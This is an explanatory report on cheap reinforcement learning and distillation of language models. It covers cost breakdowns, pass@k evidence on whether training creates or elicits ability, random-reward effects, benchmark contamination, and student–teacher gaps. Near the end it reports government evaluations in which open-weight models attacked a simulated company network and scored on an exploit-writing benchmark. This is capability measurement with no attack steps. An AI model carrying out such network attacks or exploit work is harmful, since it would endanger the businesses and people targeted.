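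A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail, because every reward then equals the group's average. If the model solves a problem half the time, a group of eight attempts will include both successes and failures 99% of the time. At a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups will include both, and the developer pays for the rest without any benefit. This makes reinforcement learning expensive for a weak model, and explains why some of the cheapest projects started from a model that could already reason fairly well.

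### Reinforcement learning on a small budget in 2025

In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used two GPUs and started with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model that had no reasoning training. They chose two very simple tasks, multiplication and the Countdown numbers game. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, so 3, 7 and 25 can make 100 as 25 × (7 − 3). A short program can check the answer. According to the project page, the cost was below $30, and the model learned by itself to check its work and search through alternatives.

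The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* presented the result as a copy of R1 and compared its cost with the less than $6 million that DeepSeek had reported for its own model. But Pan, whom the article quotes, claimed only that his team had reproduced R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experiment in applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, in the Countdown game. Success at Countdown shows that the method works on a small model, but it doesn't give the model R1's abilities in mathematics, programming or other areas.

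In a 2025 post, Luo, Tan and colleagues describe training DeepScaleR to solve competition mathematics problems. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs, and trained it further on about 40,000 mathematics problems with answers. To save compute, they kept the model's answers short at first, then raised the limit to 16,000 and later 24,000 tokens. Training took 3,800 GPU-hours on A100s, an older Nvidia chip, and cost about $4,500. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, and its average over five mathematics tests rose from 48.9% to 57.0%.

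Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025), in *Tina*, started from the same distilled model and cut the cost further with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For example, LoRA can adjust a layer's 2,000 by 2,000 grid of weights (4 million) using two grids of 2,000 by 16 (64,000 numbers in total). The team ran everything on two L40S GPUs, which rented for about $1 per hour each.

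Their best model was trained on 7,000 problems. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 23.3% to 43.3%, and its average over six tests rose from 41.2% to 50.6%. Training cost $8 and testing cost $1.

Wang and colleagues retested DeepScaleR under the same conditions and got 36.7% on AIME 2024, below the 43.1% its developers had reported. The starting model also scored lower, so DeepScaleR's training still added about 13 points. Tina's AIME scores are unstable. In one comparison, changing only the size of the LoRA addition lowered the AIME 2024 score from 46.7% to 20.0% and raised the AIME 2025 score from 20.0% to 30.0%, while the average over six tests changed by 1.5 points. They also report the best checkpoint, or saved version, from each training run, which makes the results look a little better than a typical run would.

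### From puzzles to coding agents

By the end of 2025, a few thousand dollars could buy much higher scores in mathematics. Xu and colleagues at Sina Weibo, a Chinese social media company, put the total training cost of their VibeThinker-1.5B at $7,800. They first fine-tuned the model to solve problems in many different ways, then trained it with a variant of GRPO that gave extra weight to problems it solved about half the time. Its scores rose from 6.7% to 80.3% on AIME 2024 and from 4.3% to 74.4% on AIME 2025, slightly above those of the original R1, which is more than 400 times larger.

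A larger version followed in June 2026. In *VibeThinker-3B*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B base model on traces from unnamed "strong teacher models", then used reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and science. Their main claim is about the model's small size, not its price. The model scored 94.3% on AIME 2026, level with DeepSeek V3.2 at 94.2% and ahead of Gemini 3 Pro at 91.7%.

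VibeThinker-3B is much weaker on questions that need broad knowledge. It scored 70.2% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 91.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. The developers argue that a small model can hold a compact method for solving well-defined problems but has no room for the facts. In programming, 96.1% of its submissions to problems from eight recent LeetCode contests passed, compared with 86.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. The 3-billion-parameter model's large lead over Opus reflects skill at contest problems more than ability to do software work.

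The most useful small-budget result of 2026 for that kind of work comes from a coding agent. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real requests to fix or change open-source software. For each request, the agent has to find the relevant code and write a change that passes the project's tests. Training raised the share of tasks it completed from 24.4% to 49.5%.

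The training examples came from GLM-4.6, a large open-weight model. The researchers gave it a piece of software, a randomly chosen function, and a vague prompt about a type of bug related to that function. GLM-4.6 explored the code, made a change, and wrote a description of the change as if someone had requested it. It then tried to make the same change again, working only from the description. The records of both attempts, including every command and edit, became the fine-tuning examples.

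Earlier methods kept only examples that passed software tests, which required a working test system for each project. Shen and colleagues instead compared the two versions of the change line by line. In their experiments, which used up to 7,400 examples, the student learned just as well even without this check. They suggest that a failed attempt can still show how to search through code and turn a request into an edit.

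For $2,000, including the cost of generating the examples, their method beat earlier agents whose developers had released everything, including the data. Matching Devstral-Small-2, a strong open-weight model that scored 50.0%, cost about $9,000, so the 49.5% result reflects the higher cost. They estimate that reinforcement learning would have cost 26 times as much for the same performance.

However, the comparison with Devstral-Small-2 holds only when both models can read 32,000 tokens at a time. Devstral-Small-2 reaches 68.0% with 256,000 tokens, while SERA, which was trained on shorter records, reaches 54.2% with 64,000. Shen and colleagues also expect the teacher to limit this approach. They think reinforcement learning may be the only way to improve when no stronger model exists to copy.

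Reinforcement learning costs more for agents because each attempt is a long series of actions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model with 80 rounds of GRPO per run, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task. That makes 10,240 attempts per run, each with up to 80 tool calls. Fine-tuning on another agent's work needs much less equipment. *SWE-Next* (2026) used eight A100s for all of its fine-tuning.

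For a simpler agent, even reinforcement learning can be cheap. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes training a 0.8-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using one machine with four GPUs. The model gave exactly the right answer 9.2% of the time before training and 27% to 31% afterwards, averaged over seven tests. Rewarding only exact answers worked worst. Partial credit probably worked better because a weak model's attempts are often all wrong, and GRPO can learn from them only if some score higher than others.

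### What the headline prices include

None of the prices in the table include salaries or the pretraining of the starting model. They differ in what else they leave out.

| Project | Headline price | What it covers | What else it leaves out |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Sky-T1 | $450 | The final fine-tuning run | Building QwQ and generating its traces; rewriting them with GPT-4o-mini; trial runs |
| s1 | 7 GPU hours, about $20 | The final fine-tuning run | Building Gemini and generating 59,000 traces; screening the questions; comparison runs |
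| LIMO | 817 examples, no price | Not applicable | Building R1 and the other teachers; screening tens of millions of problems; selecting solutions |
| TinyZero | Under $30 | One run on a puzzle | Development and failed runs; it had no teacher |
| DeepScaleR | $4,500 | The reinforcement learning run | Building R1 and distilling it into the starting model; other experiments |
| Tina | $9 | Training and testing the best saved version | Building R1 and distilling it into the starting model; all other runs |
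| SERA | $2,000 or $9,000 | Generating the examples and training on them | Building the teacher; the experiments that led to the method |

DeepScaleR and Tina both began with a model already distilled from R1, so DeepSeek had already paid part of the cost of their results. Luo and colleagues, who developed DeepScaleR, estimated that using R1's training settings directly would have taken at least 70,000 A100 hours, even on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, or about $83,000 at the hourly rate they paid. They attribute their savings to starting with the distilled model and gradually increasing answer length.

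These omissions don't matter to a newcomer, who can download Qwen2.5 or R1 without paying for its training, so the relevant price is that of the extra step. But comparing that price with the full cost of developing R1 or an OpenAI model would be wrong, because the small project relies on that kind of development work.

The newcomer does, however, have to pay for failed runs. Wang and colleagues, who are unusually open about this, spent $526 on all the experiments in their paper, almost 60 times the $9 in the headline. Finding the best saved version of the winning run meant training and testing the others too, for a total of $31. NovaSky also had setbacks while developing Sky-T1. Its first 32-billion-parameter model, trained only on mathematics, reached 43.3% on AIME 2024, but adding programming examples lowered that to 36.7%, and the group had to find a new mixture to recover the loss. It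 had also tried models of 7 and 14 billion parameters, with little success.

The teacher model's answers can cost more than the training. Shen and colleagues estimate that examples written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for SWE-smith, an earlier coding project, cost about $0.52 each. At that price, the 4,776 examples in their comparison would have cost about $2,500. After training on those examples, Qwen3-32B completed 25.3% of the SWE-bench tasks, only slightly more than the 24.4% it completed before.

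Labour is probably the largest cost missing from the headline figures. The SERA team began with three researchers and 32 GPUs, and a month's pay for three people in the United States would normally exceed $9,000. Some groups also had free equipment. Two cloud companies supported NovaSky, and a compute grant paid for the small search agent. A well-run project of this kind therefore costs at least tens of thousands of dollars including people's time, though repeating it from the published code and data can cost as little as the headline figure.

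## Does cheap training create ability or bring it out?

A small training budget can greatly raise a model's scores, but higher scores don't show where the ability came from. The training may have taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before, or it may only have elicited ability, so that the model now reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally.

If cheap training only brings out existing ability, a newcomer with a small budget depends on the best base model that someone else has released. If it creates ability, the newcomer could start with a weaker model and keep improving it.

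### Giving a model many attempts

Researchers study this by giving a model many attempts at each problem, before and after training. They use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, so its pass@1 is 5%. The chance that 64 attempts all fail is $0.95^{64}$, or about 4%, so its pass@64 is about 96%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems.

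Researchers don't know $p$, so they collect $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how many of the possible groups of $k$ attempts include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. For example, a model might start out solving each of a test's two problems 5% of the time. If it solves one of them 90% of the time after training and never solves the other, its pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but its pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

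### More reliable on mostly the same problems

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in real models. For mathematics, it compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B with versions trained with reinforcement learning. It also tested programming models and a model that answers mathematical questions about images.

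The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

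In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others as training went on. The table gives percentage scores.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
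| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Lucky guesses could distort these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6.

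Training reduces coverage less consistently than it improves reliability. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, three of the trained models scored slightly above the starting model at 256 attempts on the new problems. On MATH500, all six did, though by about a point at most. The safer conclusion is that the training added little coverage, rather than that it always removes some.

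Distillation did better on this measure. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's outputs, and the resulting model scored well above the original at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested. A likely reason is that R1's answers contained methods the original model would almost never have found by itself.

### Gains from random rewards

If training only elicits ability, the rewards may not need to be very accurate. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before this training.

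| What earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---:|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a coin toss decided | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The random and wrong-answer rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Even with Qwen, correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions were newer than the model. The other rewards changed Qwen's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

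Shao and colleagues trace much of the gain to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code above 90%, even with random rewards. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered the score of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19 points, because that model was less accurate with code than without it.

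Coin tosses should push a token's probability up as often as down, so it is odd that they can strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues propose that the cause is the limit GRPO places on each change. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, point out that this limit can favour upward pushes. If it is 20% and a token starts at a probability of 0.85, the upper bound is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so upward pushes are never stopped. The lower bound is 0.68, and below it only upward pushes have any effect. On balance, tokens that were already likely become likelier. When Shao and colleagues removed the limit, the steady improvement disappeared, and scores rose or fell by chance.

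Wu, Zhang and colleagues think the main reason is that Qwen's pretraining data included the test questions. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem. It completed the remaining text word for word for 54.6% of the problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%. Llama3.1-8B's figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, neither model could complete any of the problems.

They then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it. The model trained with correct rewards also did better than the starting model's best of 16 attempts. This is some evidence of new ability, though 16 is a small number of attempts.

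Part of the reported gain may also come from a low starting score. Qwen's base models do worse when questions are in the official chat format, and some of the improvement from training only makes up for that loss. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original with a better prompt, such as one with a few worked examples.

The explanations are compatible, and researchers haven't settled how much each contributes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites a later study that also found gains in other model families and concluded that the effect of GRPO's limit was too small to explain them.

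These findings cast doubt on some of the 2025 results from cheap training, because most of those projects started from Qwen2.5 models or their descendants and reported scores on MATH500 and AIME 2024. Given 60% of the text of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete six of the 30 AIME 2024 problems word for word, but none from AIME 2025. Part of a gain on AIME 2024 may therefore come from recall.

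### A few hundred examples

Ye and colleagues claim that their training on 817 examples brought out ability the model already had. They hypothesize that a few examples are enough if the model learned the necessary knowledge in pretraining and the examples show it how to use that knowledge in long, careful reasoning.

The best evidence for the first condition is that the same examples improved the older Qwen1.5 model only slightly. The evidence for the second comes from training models on solutions of different quality to the same 500 problems. Training on the best solutions, which explained and checked their steps, led to scores about 15 points higher on AIME 2024 than training on the worst.

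The model also improved on problems unlike its training examples. The training set had no problems in Chinese, yet the model's score on a 2024 Chinese school competition rose from 27.3% to 75.4%. The 817 examples seem too few to have taught that much mathematics, and more plausibly taught the model to work at length and check itself.

However, some of the solutions came from R1, a much stronger model, so the student may have learned methods as well as habits. Ye and colleagues suggest that any sophisticated reasoning ability might be brought out this way, but they tested only mathematics and science questions with definite answers.

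### What longer training adds

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from ProRL, an Nvidia project that continued reinforcement learning for much longer than most earlier experiments. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes how the developers took the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. To stop the model from settling too early on one way of answering, they penalised it for moving away from a reference copy of itself, and periodically replaced that copy with a newer version.

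ProRL's training took about 16,000 H100 GPU hours, or roughly $48,000 at the $3 per hour that NovaSky paid. Average single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles. ProRL argues that when reinforcement learning seems unable to add ability, it is mainly in fields such as mathematics, where the starting model has already had a lot of training.

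Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom had worked on ProRL, tested this on each question separately in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the starting model and the trained one the same number of attempts, from 1,024 to 16,384 depending on the test. On one hard type of graph-colouring puzzle, the starting model was right 12% of the time and ProRL's model 96%, but with 2,048 attempts both solved every example.

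On three other puzzle types, ProRL's model still solved more than the starting model at the largest number of attempts. Across 3,404 questions, its second version solved 48 that the starting model never did, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Some of these gains and losses are due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts may or may not solve it in a given test. The 14-billion-parameter models in the study also lost more questions than they gained, though the numbers were small.

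ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 training steps. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) restarted progress by having the model make 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. If a model solves a problem once in 500 attempts, it has about a 3% chance of getting a success to learn from in 16 attempts, and about a 64% chance in 512.

The gains were small for the amount of compute used. After 174 hours on 64 H100s, or about 11,000 GPU hours, the mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 and the programming score from 52.0 to 54.2. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the model could solve any problems it couldn't solve before.

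Experiments from 2026 support both sides:

- *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) compares Qwen2.5 models before and after reinforcement learning on six benchmarks. At 14 billion parameters, pass@1 rose from 37.7% to 54.6%, while pass@64 stayed at 77.4%.
- *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looks at 29 school mathematics problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In the same study, though, 2,000 further steps beyond an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which its authors attribute partly to a modest improvement in reasoning.
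- *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems the base model failed 256 times became solvable during training. It blames the loss of other problems on continued training with questions the model can already answer.
- *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that the order of training matters. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. After supervised fine-tuning, it raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32.

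These results rule out the strongest version of each position. Reinforcement learning can make some previously unsolved problems solvable within a realistic number of attempts, but in most of these experiments it mainly improved reliability. The largest model tested has 32 billion parameters, and even the longest training runs are small by the standards of leading companies, so the experiments are good evidence about cheap training but weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do at the frontier.

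### When reliability becomes a new ability

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a strict definition, under which training expands ability only if the model can now solve a problem that the original couldn't solve with any number of attempts. No experiment can directly establish that the original would never succeed. A language model normally assigns at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including the correct solution. Even 256 failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

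One practical standard is whether the model can find the solution in a reasonable number of attempts. By that standard, making a model more reliable at small steps can give it the ability to do a long task it couldn't do before. If training raises a model's success rate from 50% to 95% on each of 20 necessary steps, its chance of completing the task rises from about one in a million to 36%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues similarly that reinforcement learning creates new abilities by improving simple skills until the model can combine them.

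Elicitation is therefore more valuable than the word suggests, but it still depends on the base model having the simple skills. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a consensus that reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the edge of its competence. On tasks far beyond that edge, every attempt fails, so the model has nothing to learn from.

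A newcomer can test a base model for this before paying for a training run. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that base models with higher pass@k generally also did better after reinforcement learning. If a base model never solves the relevant kind of problem in a few hundred attempts, a small reinforcement learning budget will probably achieve little. The newcomer could better spend the money on examples from a stronger teacher, or wait for a better open model.

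## How close does the student come to the teacher?

A student model can nearly match its teacher on one kind of task and stay far behind on others. The gap depends on the student's size and pretraining, what the training examples cover, and how unfamiliar the test is.

### Copying ChatGPT's style

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and announced that they had almost caught up with it. Vicuna's developers, for example, claimed 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) examined these claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training their own imitations from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and Meta's LLaMA (7 and 13 billion). They used public ChatGPT conversations as training data: about 50,000 from a website where people shared them, 27,000 answers from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges from chat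 servers.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers left out programming questions because crowd workers couldn't judge them reliably.

Tests of particular abilities gave a different result. On Natural Questions, a test of facts that appear on Wikipedia, ChatGPT answered 31% of the questions correctly. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA answered 20% correctly before the imitation training and 15% after it. The training didn't raise scores on general knowledge or programming tests either, and adding more conversations didn't help.

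The imitations had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation did so 81% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation both explained a machine learning algorithm with an overview, a neat list and a summary, but everything of substance in the imitation's answer was wrong. A crowd worker without the relevant knowledge would have had trouble noticing.

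Narrow imitation worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions and trained the same LLaMA model on those alone. Its score rose from 20% to 27%, closing 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. They concluded that copying ChatGPT broadly would take an enormous and varied dataset, and that open developers would gain more from building better base models.

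### What reasoning traces changed

Most of those 2023 conversations gave answers with little of the reasoning behind them. A student trained on reasoning traces can learn how the teacher breaks up a problem and checks its work, and can use the same steps on new problems. Base models had also improved a great deal by 2025, and Ye and colleagues found that traces help better-pretrained models much more.

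DeepSeek provided the best-known demonstration in January 2025, when it released R1 and six smaller models trained on R1's outputs. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned open Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The table compares these students with R1. Scores are percentages except in the last column, which gives a rating on Codeforces, a programming contest site. LiveCodeBench also consists of contest-style programming problems.

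| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

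The 32-billion-parameter student has less than a twentieth of R1's parameters but reached 91% of R1's score on AIME 2024 and 87% on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. However, R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the difference in size is smaller than it looks.

DeepSeek also tested whether the student could have done as well without a teacher. It trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science. That model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench, 7 to 26 points below the distilled model. The test covered only one reinforcement learning recipe, and R1 got its own ability from reinforcement learning on a much larger base model. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the existing frontier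 may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Where the loss grows

The gap widens as the student gets smaller and the problems get harder. On MATH-500, the easiest of these tests, even the 1.5-billion-parameter student reaches 86% of R1's score, but it reaches only 36% of R1's score on AIME and 26% on LiveCodeBench. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, the student answers 33.8% of questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

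High scores can also hide a real difference. The 32-billion-parameter student gets 5.7% of the MATH-500 problems wrong, about twice R1's 2.7%. Its Codeforces rating is 338 points below R1's. Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings, in which a gap of that size gives the weaker player an expected score of about one in eight.

Some of the gap is in reliability, which a user can make up for with extra computing power. When each model answers every AIME question 64 times and submits its most common answer, R1 scores 86.7% and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen students both score 83.3%, a difference of one question out of 30. Voting works here because the answers are whole numbers that a program can easily compare, but taking a vote among 64 different pieces of software is much harder.

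The loss can also vary between students of the same size. For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on how to choose questions and answers for distillation, then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million examples from QwQ-32B. The resulting model, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 12.4 points higher across 12 tests than DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model of the same size.

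The student still fell short of its teacher by an average of 8.9 points. It nearly matched the teacher on MATH500, scoring 90.0% to the teacher's 90.6%, but trailed by 9 points on AIME 2024, 11 on GPQA Diamond and 24 on an older set of LiveCodeBench problems. The project also required substantial compute: 22,000 H100 GPU hours to generate the examples and 25,000 A100 hours for the final training run. At the rates that NovaSky and the DeepScaleR team paid, that comes to nearly $100,000, excluding the 1,000 experiments.

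### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Researchers have often found that the most capable teacher available doesn't produce the best student. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They used distillation for pretraining, training the student to match the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary web text.

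Their measure of quality was cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. For ordinary training, the loss depends on the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

$E$ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The other constants come from fitting the formula to many training runs. For a student, Busbridge and colleagues fitted a similar formula that starts from the teacher's loss $L_T$:

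$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A'}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B'}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'},\qquad g=\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}$$

$N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from, and $\tilde L_S$ is the loss it would have reached with ordinary training on the same amount of text. The teacher's size and training data matter only through their effect on the teacher's loss, $L_T$, so they don't appear separately. The formula predicted the students' losses to within about 1%.

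The second term is the student's shortfall, the extra loss from imitating the teacher imperfectly. It shrinks if the student is larger or sees more text. But because all the constants are positive, $g$ grows as the teacher's loss falls, so a better teacher is harder to imitate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer replaces a teacher whose loss is 2.4 with one whose loss is 2.2, and the shortfall rises from 0.2 to 0.3. The student's loss falls from 2.6 to 2.5. A teacher with a loss of 2.1 might raise the shortfall to 0.45, and the student's loss would rise to 2.55.

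Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge and colleagues found that it concerns how much the student can learn in total, which depends on its training as well as its size. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a longer training run can change which teacher is best. It also notes that these measurements come from pretraining on existing text. A developer can't use them to predict how much a student will learn from a given number of reasoning traces.

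In the same experiments, ordinary training matched or beat distillation when given enough data and compute. When the compute budget also had to cover training a teacher for only one student, that student always performed worse than a model of the same size trained normally with the same total compute.

### Choosing a teacher for reasoning

Results with reasoning traces also suggest that a good model isn't necessarily a good teacher. Guha and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 sets of mathematics answers from each of three teachers. Its average mathematics score was 71.6% with QwQ-32B as the teacher, 64.8% with R1, and 49.0% with Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

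The researchers describe QwQ as the weaker model, since R1 beat it by 9 points on a programming test, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on a set of Indian engineering entrance questions. But the two were only about a point apart on average across 12 tests, and QwQ was slightly ahead on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models of similar ability differ as teachers than that weaker models make better teachers. In another comparison, the researchers replaced the answers to the s1 project's 1,000 questions. A student trained on answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.0% on AIME 2024, and one trained on R1's answers scored 56.7%.

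Nobody can reliably predict which teacher will work best, so developers have to try several. This can be cheap, and Guha and colleagues paid only about $300 through DeepSeek's API to generate each set of 31,600 answers.

A student can also reach a point where more imitation does harm. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a fully open reasoning model already fine-tuned on a large set of reasoning traces. Further fine-tuning on traces from Qwen3-32B made it worse, which its developers took as a sign that the model had little left to learn from imitation. They had more success training it to prefer the better of two answers that clearly differed in quality. In this method, the difference between the answers matters more than how good either one is.

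A student can be more accurate than its teacher. Guha and colleagues showed this on the task of classifying US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 was right 73.9% of the time. They had R1 classify each of 2,000 opinions five times, kept only the answers that agreed with the majority, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on those. Its accuracy rose from 27.1% to 81.9%, 8 points above R1's. The majority answer was presumably right more often than a single answer, so the student learned from answers that were more accurate than R1's usual output. This is again narrow imitation, on a task with only three possible answers.

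### Unfamiliar tests and long tasks

A student may do much worse on problems unlike those it trained on. The Alice in Wonderland problems are short word puzzles whose versions use different numbers but need the same reasoning, so a model that understands one version should solve them all. In Guha and colleagues' tests, OpenThinker-32B, a student of R1, solved two versions almost every time and another almost never. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent.

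Evaluations of the leading open-weight models in 2026 show a similar contrast on a larger scale. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April on benchmarks from five fields and put it about eight months behind the frontier. That is twice the average lag Epoch AI estimated for the best open-weight models around the same time, though the two used different tests and methods.

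Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM-5.2, rated the model's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI considered it probably the strongest open-weight model for software and cyber tasks. But on a software engineering benchmark that CAISI wrote itself, so that the questions could not have leaked into training data, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

The gap also shows on long tasks. CAISI and the UK's AISI had models attack a simulated company network in a series of steps that became longer and more specialised. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11, while the leading US models averaged 28.5. Because the later steps are harder, these counts understate the gap between the models. The agencies still judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended businesses by itself once someone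 had given it access to the network.

CAISI also scored Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but could not complete the hardest levels. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That is plausible, since a student has little to copy where the teacher refuses to answer or examples are rare. But a model could show the same pattern without distillation if its developer had less compute for reinforcement learning. These evaluations measure finished models, and nobody outside the companies can compare them with versions trained without a rival's outputs.

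### Small size or distillation?

Most published students are much smaller than their teachers, so losses caused by size can be mistaken for losses caused by distillation. The experiments by Thinking Machines and Xiaomi, which used students and teachers of equal size, suggest that distillation itself need not cause much loss, at least when the student can learn from the teacher's probabilities.

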